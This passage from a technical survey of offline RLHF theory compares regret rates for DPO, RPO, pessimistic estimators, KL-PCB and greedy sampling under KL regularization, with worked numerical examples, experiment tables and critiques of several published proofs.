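(w/η) · E[−log π(a|x)] + L( (1/η) · log(π/π_ref) ), again with a drawn from π_base.

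The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which raises the probability of responses drawn from π_base. The penalty on optimistic rewards therefore trains the model to imitate the baseline. The second term is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The exchange isn't always valid. A minimum of maxima is at least as large as the corresponding maximum of minima, and the two can differ. Liu and colleagues rely on a 1953 theorem by Ky Fan, which gives equality under these conditions:

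- The set of policies is convex and the objective is concave in π. Both hold here, since the reward term is linear in π and the negative KL term is concave.
- The class of reward functions is compact, and the objective is continuous in r.
- The objective is "convex-like" in r. For any two reward functions and any mixing weight, the class must contain a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average, for every policy at once.

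A convex class, such as linear rewards with bounded weights, satisfies the last condition. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any network of that size. Convex-likeness is a weaker requirement than convexity, but the paper does not verify it for a language model.

Equality of the two values is also not enough, because the learner needs the right policy. Suppose the data contain no information about two responses a and b, so the reward gap between them can be anything from −1 to 1, and suppose both π_ref and π_base choose evenly between them. Without a KL term, the max-min policy is the even mixture, whose worst-case gain is 0. In the reversed problem, the worst reward has a gap of 0, so every policy is a best response to it, including "always a", whose worst-case gain is −½. With a KL penalty,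 the only best response to a gap of 0 is π_ref, which is the max-min policy. The method needs the penalty for this step because it gives the objective a unique maximizer for each reward. The soft optimum of the minimizing reward must therefore be the max-min policy, and it has the same bound on its regret.

### The trained model

For training, Liu and colleagues take π_base to be the distribution of responses that annotators preferred. The extra term is then the log-probability of the preferred response, which DPO already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

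The paper illustrates the imitation term's effect with three responses a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset is a single comparison in which a beats b. Any policy that gives b probability 0 minimizes the DPO loss, even one that produces c half the time. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to a, but it doesn't protect against a wrong label. Response b wins such a comparison with probability 0.38, and the same loss then leads to a policy that always produces b. That policy has an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy.

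DPO also has a KL weight, but Liu and colleagues contend that it only rescales each comparison's contribution to the gradient, which still points toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The imitation term adds a separate direction to the gradient.

The trained policy differs from the policy in the theorem in several ways. The theorem concerns an exact minimizer over a class of bounded rewards, with exact averages over prompts and baseline responses. The experiments run one or two passes of gradient descent on a seven-billion-parameter network, and the imitation term reuses the same labelled responses as the preference loss. The theorem's w depends on a covering number that nobody computes for such a network, so the experiments use w = 0.005, chosen by validation loss. They seem to use KL weights of 0.01 and 0.05, whereas 1/√n would be about 0.004 for a dataset of 60,000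 comparisons and 0.012 for one of 7,000.

The experiments compare RPO with DPO in two settings, holding the other hyperparameters fixed. One starts from a fine-tuned Mistral model and uses the UltraFeedback dataset, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other starts from a fine-tuned Gemma model and uses a smaller mixture, Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K. The experiments use GPT-4 as the judge.

| Measure | RPO, Mistral | DPO, Mistral | RPO, Gemma | DPO, Gemma |
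|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the other method, 150 test prompts | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.381 | 7.278 | 7.916 | 7.688 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 23.28% | 21.15% | 15.51% | 15.36% |

RPO is ahead in every row, but the margins are small. With 150 judgements, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 4 percentage points, so neither head-to-head result is clearly different from a tie. The untuned Mistral reference model scores 5.088 on MT-Bench, so DPO alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The winning responses also keep a higher log-probability during training under RPO than under DPO, but this is weak evidence about reward because RPO's added term directly favors a higher log-probability for those responses.

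These results support adding the imitation term to DPO, which takes little extra compute. They don't measure the rate at which regret falls with n, because each setting uses one dataset at one size and has no true reward for calculating regret. Testing the 1/√n prediction would require training runs at several values of n, scored by a known reward function.

### Slow rates for the regularized value

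RPO has a KL penalty in its objective but not in its regret. This difference may not explain its slow rate, because two other analyses use the regularized objective both as the objective and to measure regret, and still obtain only 1/√n.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, treat closeness to the reference model as part of the goal. They point out that a policy that maximized only a safety reward would tend to refuse every request. They score policies by J_η and assume linear rewards as in pessimistic maximum likelihood.

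They give two offline algorithms. The first takes a policy's estimated value and subtracts the KL penalty and a penalty for the uncertainty of the policy's average features. Its regularized regret against a comparator π_c is at most 2b · ‖m(π_c)‖_M⁻¹, where b is of order √(d + log(1/δ))/γ up to the ridge term. M is the sum of the terms averaged in Σ, plus a ridge term, so the norm shrinks as 1/√n when the data cover the comparator. If v is the average feature vector of π_ref, the learned policy scores at least as well as π_ref regardless of what the data cover.

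The second algorithm subtracts an uncertainty bonus from each response's reward separately. The result is an LCB reward r̃, which with high probability lies below the true reward everywhere, and the learner returns its soft optimum. The penalty is larger, because averaging the norms of feature vectors gives at least as much as taking the norm of their average. In return, the learner can pass r̃ to any standard optimizer of a KL-regularized reward. Its bound is

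J_η(π_c) − J_η(π̂) ≤ 2b · E‖φ(x, a) − v‖_M⁻¹ − (1/η) · KL(π_c‖π̂), with a drawn from π_c.

The subtracted KL term looks like a potential source of a faster rate, but the proof loses the speed elsewhere. It starts from an exact identity:

J_η(π_c) − J_η(π̂) = E_π_c[r* − r̃] − E_π̂[r* − r̃] − (1/η) · KL(π_c‖π̂).

Pessimism makes the second average nonnegative, so the proof drops it and bounds the first average by twice the bonus. In the example with a good and a bad response and η = 2, suppose r̃ assigns the good response a reward of 0.9 instead of 1 and the bad response its correct reward. With the soft optimum as comparator, the identity becomes 0.0649 − 0.0602 − 0.0023 = 0.0024. Dropping the second average leaves 0.0626, about 26 times the true regret. Halving the error in r̃ halves the first average but cuts the regret to about a quarter, so the regularized regret falls much faster than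 the bound.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, drop the assumption that a reward function exists. People may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no reward can represent. They replace it with a function P*(x, a, b), the probability that a beats b, and define a game between two policies:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[P*(x, a, b)] − (1/η) · KL(π₁‖π_ref) + (1/η) · KL(π₂‖π_ref), with a drawn from π₁ and b from π₂.

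The comparator is the Nash policy π_*, which has the highest value against its own strongest opponent. Regret is the value of the game at (π_*, π_*) minus the learned policy's value against its own strongest opponent.

Their algorithm is exact pessimism for this game. It fits P̂ by maximum likelihood and keeps a "version space" of every preference function whose predictions on the data differ from P̂'s by a total squared error of at most log(M/δ), where M is the size of the class. It then picks the policy with the best worst case over both opponents and preference functions in that set. With probability at least 1 − δ, up to the constant in a union bound, the regret is at most

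4 · √(2 · log(M/δ) · C_game/n).

This bound has no factor like (1 + e^R)² because the learner never converts probabilities into rewards. But its coverage condition is demanding because C_game takes the worst case over opponents, so the data must cover the Nash policy paired with every possible opponent policy.

Ye and colleagues doubt that real data meet this condition. They cite a report of average density ratios above e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, during RLHF training. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between instruction-tuned Gemma models with seven billion and two billion parameters. A comparator that far from π_ref would add 4.6 to the RPO bound at 10,000 comparisons. They conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the optimal policy, and turn to collecting new comparisons during training.

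The proof of the rate splits the regret into five differences. Four are at most zero, either because the policies involved are optimal or because the version space contains P*. The fifth compares the same pair of policies under P* and under the least favorable P, so the KL terms cancel and only the estimation error remains. The bound for a variant with an uncertainty bonus has an extra −(1/η) · KL(π_*‖π̂), as the LCB method's bound does, and its leading term is still of order 1/√n.

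The bound for the first algorithm of Xiong and colleagues is the same for every η. As η grows, the KL penalty shrinks and J_η approaches J_0, for which Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can converge faster than 1/√n in the worst case. A bound with the same constants for every η therefore can't be faster than 1/√n either. Any faster bound must get worse as η grows, and its proof must use the curvature that the KL term gives the objective.

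## The 1/n rate for the KL-regularized objective

In the last numerical example, a learner underestimated one reward by 0.1 and lost only 0.0024 in regularized value. Proponents of the fast rate generalize this observation. They argue that people who tune language models want to maximize J_η, and that small reward errors cause much smaller losses under J_η than under J_0.

### The regularized value as the goal

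Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nearly all RLHF practice maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. Regularized regret therefore measures how much a training run loses because its reward model is imperfect, with the rest of the run held fixed. Reward regret against the best response instead measures the distance to a policy that the run was not meant to produce. They add that theories of pure reward maximization often assume a deterministic optimal policy, which is unsuitable for a generative model. A request for a poem, for example, has many good answers, and a deterministic policy gives only one.

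Some evidence also supports the earlier argument that the penalty preserves abilities the comparisons never tested. Preference tuning often erodes such abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. The same paper cites results in which preference training without regularization lowered scores on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K.

The paper's empirical case for efficiency is weaker. It compares chatbots tuned on fewer than 100,000 samples with older deep reinforcement learning, which needed far more. But the chatbots start from large pretrained models, which could explain the difference even if the KL penalty had no effect on efficiency.

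A near-tie gives a better reason to expect faster learning. Suppose π_ref chooses evenly between two responses, η = 2, and one response is better by 0.1, but the learner can't tell which from the data. Under J_0, a learner who always gives the wrong response loses 0.1. Under J_η, the soft optimum gives the first response probability 0.55 if it is better and 0.45 if it is worse, and a learner who picks the wrong one of these two policies loses only 0.01. If the gap shrinks to 0.01, the two losses become 0.01 and 0.0001. The worst-case problems behind the 1/√n lower bound are near-ties like this one, with gaps of order 1/√n that no learner can reliably detect. Under J_η, the loss from mistakes about such gaps is only about η/n.

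### From a KL divergence to a squared error

The general argument starts from the earlier KL identity for regularized regret, which holds for every policy π:

J_η(π*_η) − J_η(π) = (1/η) · KL(π‖π*_η).

Now let π be the soft optimum of some reward estimate g, and let Δ = g − r* be the error. To see how the divergence depends on Δ, change the reward gradually from r* to g. Let π_γ be the soft optimum of r* + γΔ, so that π_0 = π*_η and π_1 is the learned policy. Its regret is

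γ · E_π_γ[Δ] − (1/η) · log E_π*_η[e^(ηγΔ)].

Differentiating with respect to γ, the terms of first order in Δ cancel and leave ηγ · Var_π_γ(Δ), the variance of the error across responses to the same prompt. At γ = 0, both the regret and its slope are zero, because π*_η is at the top of the objective. By the mean value theorem, some γ between 0 and 1 satisfies

regularized regret = ηγ · Var_π_γ(Δ) ≤ η · E_π_γ[Δ²].

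Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced this squared-error bound for this problem. (Their lemma omits the factor γ from the equality, but the inequality holds either way.) Integrating the slope instead would tighten the bound by a factor of two. An error shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change the variance, so it doesn't lower the objective. This matters for comparison data, which can't be used to detect such an error.

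The first-power argument bounds the same regret differently. Since the learned policy π̂ maximizes the objective with g in place of r*, its regret is at most

E_π*_η[r* − g] + E_π̂[g − r*].

The KL terms have dropped out, and each average is at most C times the typical error on the data, where the same C must work for both policies. A mean squared error of order 1/n then gives a regret of order C/√n, so reaching regret ε takes a sample size of order C²/ε².

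With a pessimistic g, the second average is at most zero, so only the first remains. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that for linear rewards, no dataset can improve the rate this argument gives. If every feature vector has length at most L, the width at the soft optimum is proportional to ‖m(π*_η)‖_M⁻¹, which is at least ‖m(π*_η)‖/(L√n), ignoring the ridge term. The width therefore can't shrink faster than 1/√n unless the soft optimum's average features equal the reference vector v.

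The two-response example shows the difference. The soft optimum gives the good response with probability 0.649, and g underestimates only that response's reward.

| Error in the good response's reward | Regularized regret | Squared-error bound, η · E_π*_η[Δ²] | First-power bound, E_π*_η[r* − g] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0024 | 0.013 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 0.000023 | 0.00013 | 0.0065 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000023 | 0.0000013 | 0.00065 |

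If the error were exactly 1/√n, the rows would correspond to 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 labels. The squared-error bound stays between five and six times the true regret, while the ratio of the first-power bound to the regret grows from 27 to about 2,800.

The squared-error bound averages the error under π_γ, which depends on both the unknown true reward and the estimate, but the data control the average error only under π_ref. That average may be small even when the error is large on responses that are likely under π_γ.

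### Covering every policy, and sampling twice

Zhao, Ye and colleagues deal with the unknown policy by requiring π_ref to cover everything. For a class of reward functions, define

D²(x, a) = the largest value of (g(x, a) − h(x, a))² / E_π_ref[(g − h)²]

over all pairs g and h in the class. If two functions nearly agree on the data, D²(x, a) limits how much they can disagree about one response. The all-policy coefficient D² is the largest D²(x, a) over all prompts and responses.

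Unlike the density ratio C, the coefficient D² accounts for what the reward of one response implies about the reward of another. For linear rewards, D² is at most the largest squared norm ‖φ(x, a)‖² measured in the inverse second-moment matrix of the features, and a well-designed π_ref can reduce it to order d. For unrelated rewards, D² is the maximum of 1/(ρ(x) · π_ref(a|x)) over prompts and responses. In that case, with 1,000 equally likely prompts and a response that π_ref gives with probability one in a million, D² is at least a billion.

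On a fixed dataset, the squared-error bound and this coefficient give a sample size of order ηD² log N/ε, where N is the covering number of the reward class. Zhao, Ye and colleagues reduce the cost of coverage by collecting labels twice:

1. Draw m responses from π_ref, where m is of order η²D² log N. Fit a reward to their labels and compute its soft optimum, π̂₀.
2. Draw n new responses from π̂₀, where n is of order η log N/ε. Fit the reward again to both batches and return its soft optimum.

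The first batch is large enough to bring the reward error below 1/η for every response. The final estimate also has an error below 1/η, so any reward on the path from r* to this estimate differs from the first estimate by at most 2/η. Each response's unnormalized weight therefore changes by a factor of at most e², and so does the normalizing sum. This means every intermediate policy π_γ assigns each response at most e⁴, or about 55, times the probability that π̂₀ assigns it. The second batch is sampled from π̂₀, so it controls the error on the responses π_γ is likely to produce.

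With two-stage sampling, the number of labels scales as η²D² + η/ε, so coverage is added to the 1/ε term instead of multiplying it. With η = 2, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, and leaving out constants and log N, two-stage sampling needs 6,000 labels, compared with 2 million for the one-batch analysis. The second batch requires new labels for responses from a partly trained model, so a learner with a fixed dataset can't get this saving. The paper also has a result under a different coverage condition, which bounds the density ratio for every policy within a KL divergence of 2ηB from π_ref when rewards lie between 0 and B. In that result, coverage again multiplies η/ε.

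The paper claims the first 1/ε sample size for KL-regularized contextual bandits. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first rate of this type to Tiapkin and colleagues (2023). Their result concerns pure exploration, in which a learner interacts with an environment to find a good policy.

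Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that for η > 4 and ε < 1/256, any algorithm needs at least order

min(η log N/ε, log N/ε²)

labels on some problem. The construction has M prompts with two responses each, one of them better by a small gap c, and the learner must find out which one for every prompt. The proof applies the KL identity instead of bounding the reward and the penalty separately. The first term is the smaller one when ε < 1/η, and there it matches the cost of the second batch up to constants. The same lower bound holds for preference comparisons.

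### KL-PCB: an LCB reward inside the soft optimum

Zhao, Ji and colleagues obtain the fast rate from one fixed dataset that needs to cover only the soft optimum. Their algorithm, KL-PCB (KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits), first assumes that the data contain noisy numerical rewards between 0 and 1 in place of comparisons. It has three steps:

1. Fit a reward r̄ by least squares.
2. Subtract a bonus, Γ(x, a) = β · D(x, a), to get the LCB reward r̃ = r̄ − Γ. For a finite class of N functions, β² = 128 · log(2N/δ)/(3n).
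3. Return the soft optimum of r̃.

The bonus follows from the definition of D². With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of r̄ under π_ref is at most β², so the squared error of r̄ at any single response is at most β² · D²(x, a). The true reward r* is then within Γ of r̄ everywhere, so r̃ lies between r* − 2Γ and r*.

For linear rewards, KL-PCB has the same form as the second offline algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, described earlier, for which they proved only a slow rate. KL-PCB extends that algorithm to general reward classes, but its faster rate comes from a better proof.

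That proof uses the fact that r̃ is too low. Let G(γ) be the average of Δ² under π_γ, where now Δ = r̃ − r* ≤ 0. As γ increases, the soft optimum shifts probability in proportion to Δ, which gives

G′(γ) = η · Cov_π_γ(Δ², Δ),

averaged over prompts. When Δ is never positive, Δ² is largest where Δ is lowest, so the covariance can't be positive. G is therefore largest at γ = 0, where π_γ is π*_η. The soft optimum moves away from the responses that r̃ underestimates most, so the largest errors receive less weight on the way from r* to r̃. The bound becomes

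J_η(π*_η) − J_η(π̂) ≤ η · E_π*_η[Δ²] ≤ 4η · E_π*_η[Γ²] = 4ηβ² · D²_*,

where D²_* is the average of D²(x, a) under π*_η. Since β² is of order log N/n, the sample size is of order ηD²_* log N/ε.

Overestimation would break this step. Let η = 10, and suppose π_ref gives a response of reward 1 with probability 0.999 and a response of reward 0 with probability 0.001. The soft optimum gives the bad response with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the estimated reward is 1 for both responses, the learned policy still gives the bad response with probability 0.001, and its regret is 0.0009. But η · E_π*_η[Δ²] is only 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 2,000 times smaller, because the soft optimum almost never gives the response whose reward is overestimated. If instead both responses have a true reward of 1 and the estimate for the rare one is 0, the regret is 0.0001, well within the bound of 0.01.

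This result combines KL regularization and pessimism, which people often treat as competing methods. The KL penalty makes the bound depend on the squared reward error rather than its first power, and the LCB reward lets the proof average this squared error under the soft optimum. Without the LCB bonus, the proof would have to cover every intermediate policy, although a greedy learner could use the fact that any soft optimum of a reward between 0 and 1 has a density ratio of at most e^η.

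The same fact limits how much data coverage the guarantee needs. The soft optimum's density ratio can't exceed 7.4 at η = 2 or about 22,000 at η = 10, whereas the earlier comparator had a ratio of 10³⁰ for 100-token answers. The soft optimum is easier to learn partly because a small η keeps it close to the policy that generated the data.

The constants are large here too. In the two-response example, D²(x, a) is at most 5 for the good response and 1.25 for the bad one, so D²_* is at most 3.7. With 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 13,300/n. The first-power argument gives a second bound for the same policy, 2 · E_π*_η[Γ], which is at most about 78/√n.

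| Target regularized regret | Labels by the fast bound | Labels by the first-power bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 133,000 | 615,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 million | 61 million |

The two bounds cross near 29,000 labels, where both are about 0.46. No policy in this example can have a regularized regret above 0.52, so the fast bound is tighter almost as soon as either bound is informative.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the same monotonicity in reverse to online learning. If the estimate is too high everywhere, G is largest at γ = 1, so they can take the average under the learned policy, from which an online learner can collect data. Their algorithm's total regret over T rounds grows only as log T.

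Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) show that, under single-policy coverage, pessimism also produces a 1/ε rate when the penalty is the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π). They needed a new proof because the counterpart of G′ for forward KL can be positive or negative even when the reward estimate is too low.

### Two measures of coverage

For the original penalty, Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For η > 4 log 2 (about 2.8) and any C between 2 and e^(η/4), they construct a problem whose soft optimum has a density ratio of at most C, and on which any algorithm needs at least order

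min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · C · log N

labels once ε is small enough. Earlier lower bounds contained either η log N/ε or C, but not their product.

Each prompt in the construction has a common response and a rare one, which π_ref gives with probability 1/C. The rare response's reward is higher by just enough that the soft optimum gives each response about half the time. For example, if C = 20 and η = 12, the rare response's reward must be about 0.245 higher. The rare response then makes up half of the soft optimum's responses but only a twentieth of the data.

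The proof raises or lowers the rare response's reward by δ, separately for each of S prompts. Each prompt has about n/(SC) labels for that response, so the learner can't reliably detect a δ of order √(SC/n). By the KL identity, a policy's regrets at each prompt under the raised and lowered rewards add up to at least the smaller of ηδ²/8 and 3δ/10. Substituting this δ into the first expression gives a regret of order ηSC/n. There are 2^S versions of the problem, so log N is of order S.

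The upper bound has D²_* where the lower bound has C, and neither measure controls the other in general. Two examples from the paper show how far apart they can be:

- Three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and π_ref rarely gives the third. The soft optimum gives the third half the time, so its density ratio can be as large as desired. But the third response's reward is the sum of the other two, which the data measure well, and D²_* stays below 12.
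- In a problem with d responses whose rewards are unrelated, the reference policy spreads a small probability over all but one of them. Here D²_* is of order d · C. Estimating one response's reward reveals nothing about the rest.

KL-PCB can therefore need fewer labels than the lower bound on problems like the first, because the lower bound only means that some problem requires that many. On problems like the second, the upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of d, and the paper leaves open whether a better algorithm or proof could remove this factor.

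| Result | Data | Coverage measure | Labels for regularized regret ε, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB reward, first-power analysis (Xiong and colleagues) | Fixed | One comparator | d/ε² |
| Squared-error analysis with all-policy coverage | Fixed | D² | ηD² log N/ε |
| Two-stage sampling | A second batch from the tuned model | D², in the first batch only | (η²D² + η/ε) log N |
| KL-PCB | Fixed | D²_* | ηD²_* log N/ε |
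| Lower bound for any method | Fixed | C | min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · C · log N |

### From observed rewards to comparisons

Human annotators in RLHF usually compare answers instead of giving numerical rewards, so the result must also hold for comparison data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues replace least squares with maximum likelihood and change the definition of D²(x, a) to allow for unknown shifts b(x) that depend only on the prompt. The new numerator is the smallest value of (g(x, a) − h(x, a) − b(x))² over these shifts. The new denominator is the variance of g − h under π_ref, averaged over prompts.

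The fitted reward may now be too high by b(x) for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the bonus no longer guarantees an underestimate. But r̃ − b lies below r*, and it has the same soft optimum as r̃ because b depends only on the prompt. The proof therefore uses r̃ − b, and the algorithm doesn't need the value of b.

The theorem gives a sample size of order η/ε times the smaller of D²_* and C, but the last line of the printed proof contains only D²_*. The argument for C has a gap. A density ratio can convert an error under π_ref into an error under π*_η, but the error of the LCB reward includes the bonus. The bonus's mean square under π_ref is β² times the average of D²(x, a), which equals the number of prompt–response pairs when the observed rewards are unrelated. The paper claims that its upper and lower bounds match for comparisons, but that claim relies on the version with C, so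 the printed proof doesn't establish the match.

The lower bound for comparisons is of order ηC log N/ε when ε is small. It uses the same common and rare responses. A comparison says something about the rare response only when the pair contains one of each, which happens about 2/C of the time. (For larger ε, the theorem has C²/ε², while the argument in its proof supports only C/ε².)

Learning from comparisons also takes more samples when the reward range is wide. In two-stage sampling, if rewards lie between 0 and B, both batches grow by a factor of e^B, which is about 2.7 for B = 1 and 148 for B = 5. This factor has the same cause as γ and κ in the bounds on exact pessimism.

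### Simulations

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested two-stage sampling on synthetic data with five responses, ten-dimensional prompts and a uniform π_ref. They ran each setting ten times. With two batches of equal size, two-stage sampling had much lower regularized regret than the same number of comparisons drawn from π_ref alone. The strength of the KL penalty also markedly affected the number of comparisons needed.

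Zhao, Ji and colleagues ran KL-PCB in three settings. The first is a two-response problem from their lower-bound proof, with each point averaged over 100 trials. They fitted a line to log regret against log n, where a 1/n rate gives a slope of −1. They report that the fitted slopes agree with this value under different reference policies.

The second setting has 100 responses with random unit-length features in 20 dimensions. The reference policy is either uniform or a mixture that mostly chooses among the worst responses:

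| Weight on the uniform policy | Where the remaining weight goes | Reference probability of each good response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | The 4 worst responses | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | The 20 worst responses | 0.0005 |

The regret curves for the three reference policies stay a consistent distance apart, as expected from a bound that multiplies coverage by 1/n. With a χ² penalty, which grows faster than KL when π moves far from π_ref, the curves nearly coincide for large n.

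The third setting uses MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each image serves as a prompt, the ten digits are the possible responses, and a classifier supplies the features. One reference policy is uniform, while the other gives the answer 0 half the time and is otherwise uniform. Regret differs considerably between the two policies at small n, but the difference disappears as n grows. This is consistent with the coverage bounds but doesn't follow from them. The two policies also differ only mildly in coverage, since the second just halves the reference probability of the other nine digits.

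These experiments support the 1/n rate in small problems with known rewards, without language models or human annotators. The paper doesn't report running the KL-regularized learner without its uncertainty bonus, so the results can't show whether pessimism was necessary for the rate.

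## The case for dropping pessimism once the objective is regularized

KL-PCB reaches the 1/n rate by subtracting an uncertainty bonus from every estimated reward. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu and colleagues argue that the learner can skip this step. They prove a 1/n rate on a fixed dataset for a greedy estimator that fits a reward by maximum likelihood and returns its soft optimum. If that guarantee is enough, the computational objection to pessimism no longer matters, because the learner only has to fit a reward model and run a KL-regularized optimizer, which is roughly what practitioners already do.

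Their argument is that the KL penalty limits how far a wrong reward estimate can move the policy.

### Why data from π_ref cover every soft optimum

Let g be any reward function with values between 0 and 1. Its soft optimum is

π_g(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · e^(η·g(x,a)) / Z(x).

The factor e^(η·g(x,a)) lies between 1 and e^η. Z(x) is the average of that factor under π_ref, so it lies between 1 and e^η too. Dividing one by the other gives

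e^(−η) ≤ π_g(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ e^η.

All-policy coverage is an unrealistic assumption for arbitrary policies, but a KL-regularized learner can only return soft optima, which satisfy it automatically with C at most e^η. (If rewards span a range B instead of 1, the limit is e^(ηB).) This bound holds for the soft optima of the true reward, the fitted reward and every reward on the path between them. It is not guaranteed for a learner that maximizes J_0, because that learner chooses one response per prompt, however rarely π_ref gives it.

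In the three-response example, a single misleading label sent the fitted reward of response 3 to infinity. If the reward class is instead capped at 1 and π_ref gives response 3 probability 0.001, then at η = 2 the greedy policy gives it probability at most 0.0074, however misleading the label was. At η = 10, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 22, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

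### The offline guarantees

The proof starts from the squared-error bound of the last section, η · E_π_γ[Δ²]. Since the intermediate policy π_γ is a soft optimum, the average squared error under it is at most e^η times the average under π_ref. Given the data, the average under π_ref is at most of order log N/n.

For Bradley–Terry preferences, Wu and colleagues state that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regularized regret against the soft optimum is at most ε once

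n ≥ 6η · e^(2η+1) · C_ref · log(N/δ)/ε.

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions. C_ref is the largest ratio of the probability that π_ref generates a pair of responses to the probability that the data source does, so it equals 1 when the data come from π_ref. The paper calls this single-policy coverage, but the policy is π_ref rather than the comparator, so the condition differs from the one for KL-PCB.

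The printed proof has two slips with opposite effects. It omits a square when it converts errors in label probabilities to errors in rewards, which makes the leading constant about four times too small. It also applies the factor e^η for both responses in a pair, although one of them already comes from π_ref, so e^(2η) could be e^η.

The second theorem covers general preferences, where no reward function need exist and the comparator is the Nash policy of the game that Ye and colleagues defined. That policy is also a soft optimum. The "reward" of a response is its probability of beating a response drawn from the Nash policy itself, which lies between 0 and 1, so the same ratio bound applies. The learner fits the preference function by maximum likelihood and returns the Nash policy of the fitted game. The theorem requires

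n ≥ 8η · (e^(2η) + 4η² · e^(8η)) · C_ref · log(N/δ)/ε.

Ye and colleagues had obtained only a 1/√n rate for this regret, using pessimism. The new exponent is large because errors in the fitted preferences also cause errors in the estimated opponent. In bounding the difference between the opponent the learner prepared for and the strongest real one, the proof picks up four factors of e^η and then squares them. At η = 1, the multiplier on C_ref · log(N/δ)/ε is about 95,000, compared with 120 for Bradley–Terry.

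The paper's simulations don't test either theorem. They are all online, and they compare greedy sampling with optimism, which favours uncertain responses to explore them. The problems have six responses and five-dimensional prompts, with η = 1 and five repetitions. The greedy and optimistic learners converge at similar rates, but the greedy one has slightly higher total regret. Additional runs of the greedy learner go up to η = 3, where e^η is only about 20.

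### What the factor e^η costs

A learner can always ignore the data and return π_ref, so a guarantee is informative only if it is smaller than the regret of π_ref. The table gives the largest regularized regret π_ref can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the number of comparisons needed for the Bradley–Terry bound to fall below it. The calculation assumes 1,000 candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05 and data from π_ref.

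| η | e^η | Largest regret of π_ref | Comparisons needed, as printed | Comparisons needed, with both slips corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 9,700 | 14,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.48 | 37 million | 990,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.67 | 1.2 trillion | 210 million |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.80 | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.8 trillion |

With 60,000 comparisons, the corrected bound stops being informative at an η of about 2.4. The KL weights in the RPO experiments seem to correspond to η = 20 and η = 100.

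No method can avoid all of this dependence on η, because the soft optimum itself can be hard to cover. But e^η is a worst case, and many problems are much easier. If π_ref already gives the best response half the time, the soft optimum's density ratio is at most 2 for every η, and a pessimistic learner's guarantee is correspondingly better. The greedy guarantee still contains e^η, because its proof has to cover every policy the learner might return by mistake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds have an extra exponential factor compared with optimistic methods, and leave open whether it is necessary.

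### A dataset that defeats the greedy estimator

In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) constructs a problem in which the greedy estimator, which the paper calls the plug-in estimator, fails on data from π_ref. Each episode has several steps, with a discount factor γ. The effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) is the average episode length and an upper bound on the total reward. The KL penalty has weight β = 1/η at each step.

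The construction works as follows.

1. Every episode starts in the same state, where the learner makes its only real choice. A main action, which π_ref takes half the time, leads to a good state with probability ¾. There are also m rare actions, each with reference probability 1/(2m), and each leads to the good state with probability ½. Otherwise the episode moves to a bad state.
2. The good state pays 1 per step until the episode ends, and the bad state pays nothing. The main action is therefore worth ¾γH and each rare action ½γH.
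3. The dataset contains n steps, or about n/H episodes, and m is also about n/H. Half the episodes use a rare action, so each rare action appears half a time on average.
4. About 17% of the rare actions appear in the data and lead only to the good state, usually because they appear once and get lucky. The fitted model values each of them at γH, well above the main action.
5. If the penalty is weak enough, the soft optimum of the fitted model puts nearly all its probability on these lucky actions, which are really worth only ½γH.

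Liu simulated this with H = 20, β = 0.4 and up to 200,000 steps, which gives 10,000 rare actions. The greedy estimator's average regret was at least 0.27H, or 5.4. The regret of π_ref on this problem is about 2.1, so the learner would have done better to ignore the data and use π_ref.

Liu proves that the expected regret is at least 0.09γH when n ≥ 2000H and the temperature is low enough. If γH/β is at least 40, the result holds as long as n/H is at most e^(γH/(4β)). For the simulated H and β, this covers datasets of 40,000 to about 2.9 million steps. The problem is different for each n because the number of rare actions grows with n.

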